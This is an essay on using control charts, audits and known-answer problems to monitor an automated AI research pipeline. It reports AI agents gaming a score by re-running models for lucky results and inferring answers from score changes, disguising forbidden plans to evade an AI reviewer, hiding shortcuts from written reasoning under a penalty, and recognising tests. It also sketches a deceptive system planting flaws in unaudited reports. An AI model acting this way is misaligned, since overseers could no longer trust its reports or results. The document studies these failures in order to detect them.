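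Even a strong correlation isn't enough, because the indicator may be only a symptom of whatever causes the outcome. For example, heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died taking them as taking the placebo.

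The same could happen in the pipeline. Perhaps hard questions lead to both broken references and wrong conclusions, so reports with broken references are more often flawed. If an engineer adds a tool that repairs references, the indicator will improve at once, but the conclusions will not. A new model could even make the indicator misleading. Suppose it has a flaw rate of 15% but writes more polished reports, so the indicator flags only 12.5% of its flawed reports and 5% of its sound ones. The flagged share then falls from 11.5% to about 6%, while the flaw rate rises by half.

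Mohasel Arjomandi's data show how a predictor of retraction can stop working. When he counted retractions from September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the best predictor was the share of a journal's earlier papers that had been retracted. Journals later retracted 68 of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by this measure. When he counted from four months later, after the wave, they retracted only one of the top 1,000. The predictor had worked because publishers were retracting many papers from particular journals, and it stopped working when they finished.

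To trust an indicator, the head of the pipeline needs evidence that it moves with the flaw rate when the process changes. She would have to compare how the indicator and the final flaw rate moved after earlier changes of model or prompt, because comparing flawed and sound reports from a single model can't provide this evidence. With a new model every three months and a lag of 26 weeks, two years of records would give her about six changes to examine.

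## What happens when the AI researcher optimises the charted number?

If people train or select an AI researcher on the number they chart, that number will usually improve whether or not the research does. A lathe cuts the same way after someone starts plotting its output, but a research system that gets a score for each report and keeps whatever raises the score adapts to the auditors' methods as well as to the quality they are trying to measure.

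Factories have a version of this problem because the people who work in them can also optimise the charted number. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Deming Institute, Deming warned that anyone who runs a company on visible figures alone "will have neither company nor figures, given a little time". He added that the most important figures are unknown and unknowable, a view he credited to Lloyd Nelson. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

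The simplest case involves no training. Suppose an engineer tries 20 new prompts for the pipeline, all with the same 10% flaw rate as the old one. Auditors check 100 reports from each, and she keeps the prompt with the fewest flawed reports. On average, that prompt will have 4.8 flawed reports, so she will think she has halved the flaw rate. If she then sets the centre line at 5%, the chart will give a false alarm in about three weeks out of ten. Auditing another 100 reports from the chosen prompt would probably expose the mistake, because luck in one sample doesn't carry over to the next.

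A new sample doesn't help if the system has learned what auditors miss. Suppose 6% of reports have serious flaws that auditors recognise, 4% have serious flaws that they miss, and auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound reports. They therefore flag 10.5% of all reports. An engineer then trains the system to avoid whatever they flag. Flaws that auditors recognise fall to 2% of reports, but flaws they miss rise to 13%. The true flaw rate has risen from 10% to 15%, while the flagged share has dropped to about 6%. A CUSUM chart set to detect improvements would signal, and the training would appear to have worked.

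### A penalty on written reasoning

Something similar happened in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well that the designers didn't intend) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

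| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A chart tracking open discussion of shortcuts would have shown a 61% drop, even though the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before.

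Counting the shortcuts that the model openly mentioned would also have misled people, though less badly. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the count of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by a tenth while the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

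In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, words about shortcuts stayed about as common throughout, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Nine agents and one score

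Anthropic has tested what happens when AI agents doing research optimise a single number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

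(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

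The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained the same model many times and kept the version that happened to score best, and some worked out correct answers from how the score changed between submissions. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

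The agents had no submission limit in the main experiment, and adding one did little to stop the tricks. The tricks disappeared only when the agents were capped at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still found the same tricks.

The agents could keep checking their score on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. Tasks they hadn't optimised for provide better evidence. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human-tuned result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. The agents' improvement was real, but how much of it carried over depended on the method and the task.

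Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". That is a little too strong, because the method tried in production had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of getting the large model's preferences was too simple. The trial shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one, but it didn't test the best method.

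### Tests the agents couldn't see

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used stronger safeguards. Teams of five agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception and hallucination. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For each failure, their score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

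For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Because Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they tested the chosen ones with a different tool, Petri, in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and converses with the model. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and their gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that AI agents can reduce failures people already know how to measure.

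The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two similar benchmarks that the team hadn't optimised for, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A chart of the first benchmark would have shown a large improvement, but most of it was specific to that benchmark.

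Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring model wasn't always the safest. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with lower audit scores indicating safer models.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
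| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came by the middle of the leaderboard. A chart of the agents' best score would have kept climbing after the audited behaviour had almost stopped improving. But Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each failure, so they can't rule out slow gains towards the top.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This experiment is more relevant to production than the work on small models, but the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test of whether the model had improved.

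### Side effects outside the score

A system can also raise its score by getting worse at something nobody is scoring. The easiest way to make a chatbot look safe is to have it refuse more requests. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points but failed this check. The best submission that passed got 22 points, and it barely passed.

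The pipeline could do something similar by writing vaguer reports, since a report that avoids a definite conclusion can hardly have a serious flaw. If the head of the pipeline rewards a low flaw rate, she should also chart the share of reports that answer the question.

Such checks can miss small losses. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities. With 200 test prompts, a method failed the check only if the model's ability to follow instructions fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, but this ability fell in every case, and in five cases it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten falls in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The comparisons shared the same prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker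 than that, but a CUSUM picks up this kind of pattern.

### Measures kept out of training

Held-out tests work best when they differ in kind from the measure the system is optimising. Wen and colleagues used separate mathematics and programming tests with harder or different questions, but the agents' tricks worked on those too. The most common answer was still usually right. Auditing new reports from the pipeline in the same way would have the same weakness, since a model that has learned what auditors overlook will get past them again. Repeating the experiments would be a better test, because a team that replicated a few random reports every week could detect a rise in the flaw rate even if the auditors saw an improvement.

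Keeping a measure out of training also means keeping it out of decisions about which version to use. If the head of the pipeline tries a new prompt every week and keeps those that lower the replication failure rate, she is optimising that rate, only more slowly than a training program would. She can't avoid this completely, because a chart is useless if nobody acts on it. But an occasional alarm gives the system much less to adapt to than a score for every report. She could let engineers optimise the audit score, show them the replication results only when there is an alarm, and chart the gap between the two measures. A widening gap would suggest that the system was learning to satisfy the auditors.

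The drawback is that the withheld measure may be the best information anyone has about how to improve the reports. Google could presumably reduce the shortcuts its models discuss by training against them, but the incident suggests that it would then fail to detect some of the remaining shortcuts. When an alarm leads to a repair, the head of the pipeline should check the repair with data that wasn't used to choose it.

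Rotating auditors makes it harder for a system to learn one auditor's habits, but changing them all at once would mean starting a new baseline. The head of the pipeline could use four audit methods at a time, assign 25 of the week's 100 reports to each at random, and replace one method every few months. For several weeks before each replacement, the old and new methods should check the same reports so she can measure the difference between them. Rotation won't expose a mistake that all the auditors share. Recalculating the limits after each change can also hide slow deterioration, as it did for the charts with moving baselines.

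### Optimisation and deception

All of this can happen without an AI system intending to mislead anyone. The engineer who picks the top scorer from 20 equally good prompts mistakes luck for quality. In Google's training run, the penalty favoured reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts, which is enough to explain the change even if the model had no plan to hide them.

Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried to mislead their overseers. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method, and only one, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard. These are only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid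 detection.

The difference matters when someone introduces a new test. A system that has adapted to one measure without any intent to deceive will often do badly on a new one, whereas a deceptive system may recognise the new test and behave well until the test ends.

Standard control charts are designed for neither problem. They assume that a change in the process doesn't depend on how people measure it. When a tool chips, for example, the type of defect it produces doesn't depend on what the micrometer can detect. Even Lorden's worst case allows only for an unlucky time of change and unlucky data before it, not for an opponent who studies the chart and then chooses the new pattern of results.

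Suppose a deceptive system plants a serious flaw in one report that will influence a safety decision. There is a 75% chance that the auditors never read that report. If they do read it and find the flaw, the week's count rises by one, which will rarely trigger an alarm. If the system can tell in advance which reports they will check, it can write those carefully and put its flaws in the others. The head of the pipeline can prevent this by drawing the sample only after all the reports are finished, but that won't help against a flaw designed to get past a careful reader.

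## Which parts of an AI research pipeline can be charted now?

The people running a pipeline can already chart anything a computer can check within a day or so, such as whether references exist and whether code runs. They can also chart the results of deep audits on a random sample of outputs, though these results take longer to arrive and are less certain. They have no good way to chart whether reports are right about what their results imply, because nobody can settle that question soon after a report appears.

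### From broken references to wrong conclusions

The table starts with the measures that people can check most quickly and surely.

| Measure | Time to a verdict | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The references exist | Minutes | Whether they support the report's claims |
| The code runs | Minutes to hours | Whether it does what the report describes |
| The proof passes Lean | Minutes | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
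| The numbers come out the same again | Hours to days | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| An expert finds no serious flaw | Days | Flaws that experts miss |
| A second team gets the same result | Weeks to months | Whether the result supports the conclusion |
| Experts accept what the report infers from its results | No fixed time | Whether the experts are right |

The first four checks need few enough resources to run on all 400 reports. Suppose the code normally fails to run in 2% of reports, and an update to a software library raises this to 6%. A p-chart of all 400 signals at 17 or more failures. It would signal in the first week after the update about 19 times in 20, and would give a false alarm about once every 300 weeks.

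Passing a software check does not guarantee that a report's claim is correct. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim from the artefact that the software runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. A good tool checks the artefact reliably, but no tool can guarantee that the artefact matches the claim. If an AI system changes "odd" to "prime" when it translates a theorem, Lean may still accept the result. A script can also run without errors on the wrong subset of the data. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no program can always determine whether a translation into Lean is faithful, so a person has to make the final decision.

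Software can catch some mismatches between a claim and its formal version. It can change one assumption in the formal version and check the proof again. If the claim is supposed to depend on that assumption but the proof still passes, the formal version never used it.

Refuting a claim is often easier than confirming it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI system that designs algorithms, writes ordinary proofs for them and has panels of AI reviewers check the proofs. The reviews improved the proofs but couldn't guarantee they were correct. The system also found a three-item counterexample to a published result about an algorithm for protecting privacy. A person can check a counterexample that small much faster than a long proof, so the head of the pipeline could chart how often a search for counterexamples refutes a report, as long as she doesn't treat an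 unsuccessful search as proof that the report is right.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls research "number-go-up" when people judge it by whether a metric improved, such as how well a language model predicts text. This kind is the easiest to chart because every output comes with a measurement. It is also the kind in which an AI researcher can most easily raise the number without doing better research, so it requires a second measure that nobody optimises.

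Normal science includes most experimental work and, in Carlsmith's scheme, mathematics. People ask whether an experiment was well run, whether the hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks people have a good record of answering them, because experiments and formal methods expose mistakes. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Charts of audits and replications suit this kind of research.

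People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking about the arguments and debating them. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and alignment research on threat models and overall strategy. Disagreements in these fields can last for generations, so an auditor's current verdict is weak evidence of whether a report is right.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can test it, not on how its author arrived at it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. Work can also change category. Researchers could once only argue about deceptive AI, but they can now test some of those arguments with experiments.

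About 100 of the pipeline's 400 weekly reports address questions that no experiment can settle. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what makes an objection forceful, even when they disagree about the big questions. Auditors could therefore record whether each report answers the strongest known objections to its argument. A chart of the results would track how carefully the reports are argued, but not whether their conclusions are true.

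Some reports combine different kinds of research. A safety assessment may rest on dozens of repeatable experiments, but Carlsmith points out that combining their results into a risk estimate is partly conceptual. A control chart can track the experimental results, but not whether they were combined correctly.

### How clinical laboratories use known samples

When a laboratory measures a patient's blood sugar, staff do not know the true value, so they cannot tell from the result alone whether it is wrong. To check the machine, they run control samples with a known value through it every day.

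*Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) explains how staff plot measurements of a control material on a Levey–Jennings chart. This is a Shewhart chart with lines at one, two and three standard deviations from the laboratory's own average for that material. Many laboratories judge the points by rules that James Westgard developed. His *Westgard Rules* describes a procedure that combines five rules, usually with two or four control measurements in each run.

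| Rule | Signal | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result is more than 3 standard deviations from the average | Often random error |
| R-4s | Two results in one run are more than 4 standard deviations apart | Random error |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row are more than 2 standard deviations out on the same side | A shift |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row are more than 1 standard deviation out on the same side | A shift |
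| 10-x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the average | A shift |

Gruber and colleagues advise against treating every result beyond two standard deviations as an alarm. With two control samples, that rule gives a false alarm 8.9% of the time, so a laboratory that runs 20 tests would get about two false alarms per round.

US regulations (eCFR) generally require laboratories to run at least two controls on each day that they test patients, though some simple tests are exempt. For a test with a yes-or-no result, one control must be positive and the other negative. Staff must treat controls like patients' samples. If they replace a critical part of the machine, they must run the controls again before testing more patients.

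A new control chart needs at least 20 measurements from different days. When a new batch of chemicals shifts the average, though, ten measurements are normally enough to find the new average, because the spread usually stays the same. When the head of the pipeline changes models, she could similarly save time by keeping her old estimate of how strongly flaws in the same week's reports are correlated and measuring only the new flaw rate, if she has reason to think the correlation hasn't changed.

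### Problems with known answers

The research counterpart of a control sample is a problem whose answer the research team already knows. Some of these reference problems could come from experiments the team has replicated but not published, and others could use simulated data with a known effect built in. The team also needs negative controls, such as data with no effect, because a pipeline that always reports a discovery would be right on every problem that contains one.

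She could mix 40 reference problems a week into the ordinary questions and remove the resulting reports before anyone relies on them. If the pipeline normally gets 10% of them wrong and the error rate rises to 15%, a CUSUM chart signals after about nine weeks, with a false alarm about every 490 weeks. A chart of 100 audits by the imperfect auditors described earlier takes 11 weeks to signal. The smaller sample signals sooner because comparing an answer with a known one has very little measurement error.

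This comparison assumes that the pipeline gets worse at reference problems as quickly as at real questions. Laboratories call the equivalent property commutability, meaning that a control sample reacts the same way as a patient's sample. Manufacturers alter control material to preserve it, so a control can look wrong when patients' results are fine, or the reverse. Reference problems may be tidier than the questions clients ask. If a new model's error rate rises from 10% to 15% on real questions but only to 11% on reference problems, the reference chart will take more than two years to signal.

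The pipeline's AI agents may also recognise reference problems. *Blind testing in firearms* points out a similar difficulty in forensic laboratories, where examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test and may behave differently. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a laboratory in Houston mixes invented cases that look real into its casework.

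Hiding a test from an AI model may be harder. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some recognition may be unavoidable in safety tests, because models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for the pipeline, because answering research questions is its ordinary work.

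The best way to disguise a test question is probably to use a real one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes earlier methods that replay parts of real conversations. With one of these methods, models suspected a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. The head of the pipeline could similarly reuse clients' questions once their answers are known, but would have to make sure that the answers aren't in the model's training data, its search results or the agents' shared notes.

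She could also monitor how often the agents mention being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rates of these mentions in safety tests and in ordinary use of a language model called Beam. They were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But the report warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

Known answers are scarcest at the frontier, where nobody has solved the problems yet. A recent result is a reasonable substitute if the model hasn't seen it, but it still comes from a problem that someone could solve. For conceptual research, Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in arguments to see whether reviewers find them. This would test the reviewers, but it wouldn't show how often the pipeline makes such mistakes.

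### What people have built and proposed

In *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie argues for treating the monitoring of deployed language models as statistical process control. This means checking whether the system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether individual answers are good. An alarm could lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature, and people may then have to rebuild any guarantees about the system's accuracy. The article contains no experiments, and it leaves the user to choose the score, which is the hardest part for research.

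In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring medical AI by capability, such as summarising, instead of by task. They imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. The model occasionally leaves out information in each kind, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff pool the errors, they find the model fails on very long inputs. Under the proposal, AI judges would screen the outputs, and people would review the ones the judges flag. Kellogg and colleagues say the alarm thresholds still have to be worked out, and they expect statistical quality control to help.

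The pipeline could record the kind of each flaw and chart each kind separately. Suppose the share of reports spoiled by statistical errors doubles from 2% to 4%, raising the overall flaw rate from 10% to 12%. The CUSUM chart of all flaws takes about 24 weeks to signal the change, while a separate CUSUM chart of statistical errors takes about six. Both figures assume that auditors catch every flaw. Each additional chart also brings more false alarms.

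Eigner and colleagues' November 2026 framework could provide better data for such charts. Software lists a report's claims before checking any of them, so nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. Several tools then check each claim independently, and a person decides what ambiguous claims mean. Verdicts include "undecided" and "statement changed", which a pass/fail audit would miss. The researchers demonstrated the mathematical version on only two claims. One was ambiguous, so the software split it into two readings, then refuted one and proved the other. The framework covers exact mathematical claims well and most statistical claims partly, but doesn't cover claims that need testing against new data.

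*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) comes closest to charting real AI research. It covers the first 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system. Starting in February 2026, FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller put the papers in order and tracked an AI reviewer's scores and criticisms. Later papers generally scored higher, with fewer complaints about weak comparisons but more about narrow testing.

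Pal and Mueller didn't set control limits or check whether the papers' conclusions were right. They warn that errors by the AI author and the AI reviewer may compound, so the rising scores are weak evidence that the research improved. Helm and colleagues used control limits, but on simulated agents that weren't doing research.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) proposes that institutions follow groups of papers over time and compare early measures of quality with later corrections and replications, which is closer to what the pipeline needs. Institutions would count a growing number of papers as progress only if checking and reliability also increased.

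As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a control chart that tracks whether research outputs eventually proved correct. This may be partly because large-scale automated research is so new. If verdicts on FARS's papers took 26 weeks and a baseline needed 25 weeks of papers, the baseline wouldn't be complete until February 2027.

### A monitoring plan for the pipeline

At the costs assumed earlier, auditing all 400 reports is the better choice under Deming's all-or-none rule. The following plan is for a pipeline with too few auditors to do that.

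1. The head of the pipeline freezes the model, prompts and tools, and logs which version produced each report and which datasets it used.
2. Software runs the four automatic checks on all 400 reports.
3. Once the week's reports are finished, auditors read the ten or so that will influence safety decisions. They also audit 100 drawn at random from the rest and record the kind of each flaw.
4. A second team replicates 20 randomly chosen experimental reports.
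5. The pipeline answers 40 reference problems among its ordinary questions. The auditors get reference reports too.

She leaves the ten important reports out of the charts because they aren't a random sample. The table shows how quickly a change would show up in the other measures, assuming that reports are independent and that auditors catch 60% of serious flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound reports.

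| Measure | Items a week | Chart | Change | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each automatic check | 400 | p-chart | Failures rise from 2% to 6% | About 1 week |
| Reference problems | 40 | CUSUM | Wrong answers rise from 10% to 15% | 9 weeks |
| Random audits | 100 | CUSUM | Serious flaws rise from 10% to 15% | 11 weeks |
| Replications | 20 | CUSUM | Serious flaws rise from 10% to 15% | 17 weeks, including 2 for results |

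The rule is to investigate whenever any chart signals. Each CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 490 weeks and each p-chart about every 300, so the seven charts together give about one false alarm a year.

Ten weeks of audits would give a reasonable baseline, with the estimated flaw rate usually within two percentage points of the true one. When the pipeline gets a new model, the reference problems can provide a baseline much sooner. After 25 weeks she has 1,000 of them, and she can run them all through the new model in a few days. Software can mark most of the answers, so she can estimate the model's error rate to within about two points before it writes any reports for clients.

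### What to do after an alarm

The head of the pipeline should first find out whether the alarm is real. When a control sample gives a bad result, laboratory staff open a fresh vial in case the old one has spoiled. She should similarly check the auditors' recent verdicts on reference reports, in case the auditors have become stricter.

She should then have the auditors read more reports from the suspect weeks. In a new sample of 300, they would flag about 40 if the flaw rate had risen to 15%, and about 32 if it hadn't. With so small a difference, she would draw the wrong conclusion about one time in four, so she also needs to look for a cause, for example by rerunning the same questions with the old prompt or without a suspect tool. Meanwhile, she should hold back new reports, especially any that would affect a safety decision.

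She also has to deal with the reports clients already have. Under the same US regulations, laboratories must review every patient result since the last acceptable control run. Gruber and colleagues describe a common way to do this, retesting samples in batches of ten and working backwards until a batch needs no corrections. This works because a badly calibrated machine affects nearly every sample. It wouldn't work for the pipeline, because even after the rise to 15%, a batch of ten reports has a 20% chance of containing no serious flaw, compared with 35% at the normal rate.

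The logs and the last time the CUSUM was at zero are better guides to when the trouble began. The CUSUM gives only a rough date, so she should go back further, to the last point when she had good evidence that the pipeline was working normally. If the alarm took 11 weeks, clients have received 4,400 reports since the change. About 660 of them have a serious flaw, 220 more than at the old rate.

If the cause was a faulty dataset, the logs show which reports used it, and auditors can start with those and any that influenced a safety decision. Clients should be told not to rely on the remaining reports until someone has checked them. Any affected report that nobody can recheck should be withdrawn, just as a laboratory that can't retest a sample issues a corrected report marking the result invalid.

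An alarm justifies investigating, but it doesn't prove that a particular report is wrong or that the model is to blame. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often harmful changes happen in the pipeline. With one false alarm a year, about four in five alarms would be real if harmful changes happened four times a year, but only about one in six if they happened once every five years.

Ten weeks without an alarm on a control chart is weak evidence that the rate of serious flaws hasn't risen from 10% to 15%, and weaker still if a new model makes mistakes that auditors rarely notice. Even if the rate hasn't changed, one in ten unread reports has a serious flaw, so the absence of an alarm doesn't justify basing a safety decision on any of them.
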